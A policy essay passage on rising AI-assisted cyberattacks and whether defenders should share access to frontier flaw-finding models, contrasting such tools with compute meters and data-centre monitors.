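The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining freely available software with "cheap, capable open models" or with access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

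This supports giving everyone a weaker tool. If most attackers use open-weight models, a defender with the same model can look for the same weaknesses first. Many of the victims probably needed to install existing updates, which doesn't require frontier AI.

But attackers may not rely on weak models for long. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations. Two AI models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC again gave fairly basic advice, which was to connect fewer systems to the internet and install updates within hours.

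Restricted access gives defenders a head start only until open models catch up, as the think tank CEPS (2026) points out. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. People wasted part of that head start whenever they found a flaw in those months but did not repair it.

### Whether to give all defenders a weaker tool

A flaw-finding tool for all defenders should be at least as good as the best open-weight model. Attackers can download that model, so a consortium that offered a weaker tool would leave its members behind the attackers, even though members could get a better one for free. Capability above that level does the most good at organisations that can act on it, such as Mozilla.

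It makes sense to search widely used programs with the strongest model available, since one discovery can help every user, though attackers can still target those who don't install the fix. Nobody else will search the software that a hospital or water company runs only for itself, so that organisation is better off with a decent tool it can get than with an excellent one it has no access to.

Defenders can benefit from the strongest model without having access to it. OSS Scanner sends maintainers its findings while Anthropic keeps the model. The Cyber Verification Program now also accepts applications for some defensive products whose customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Such services could give many more people results from frontier models, although users would still depend on Anthropic and on the US government's permission.

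### Why flaw finders may be a special case

Anthropic restricts Mythos because its skill at finding software flaws also helps attackers. A meter that counts computing power or software that runs safety tests has no comparable use as a weapon, so its owner has much less reason to limit access. The disputes over Mythos are therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to share those tools.

Flaw finders are also unusually easy to accept from an untrusted supplier because users can check the results. The maintainer of radare2 could reproduce every reported crash on his own computer. If a monitor in a data centre reports no violations, that is much harder for its host and the other members to check. A rival might accept a list of flaws from an American model but refuse to let the same model read its activity logs.

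Another difference is that a repaired flaw stays repaired even if the supplier withdraws the tool the next day, which European defenders learned could happen. A monitor protects its users only while it is running, so states that share one need much firmer guarantees of continued access than ENISA had in June.
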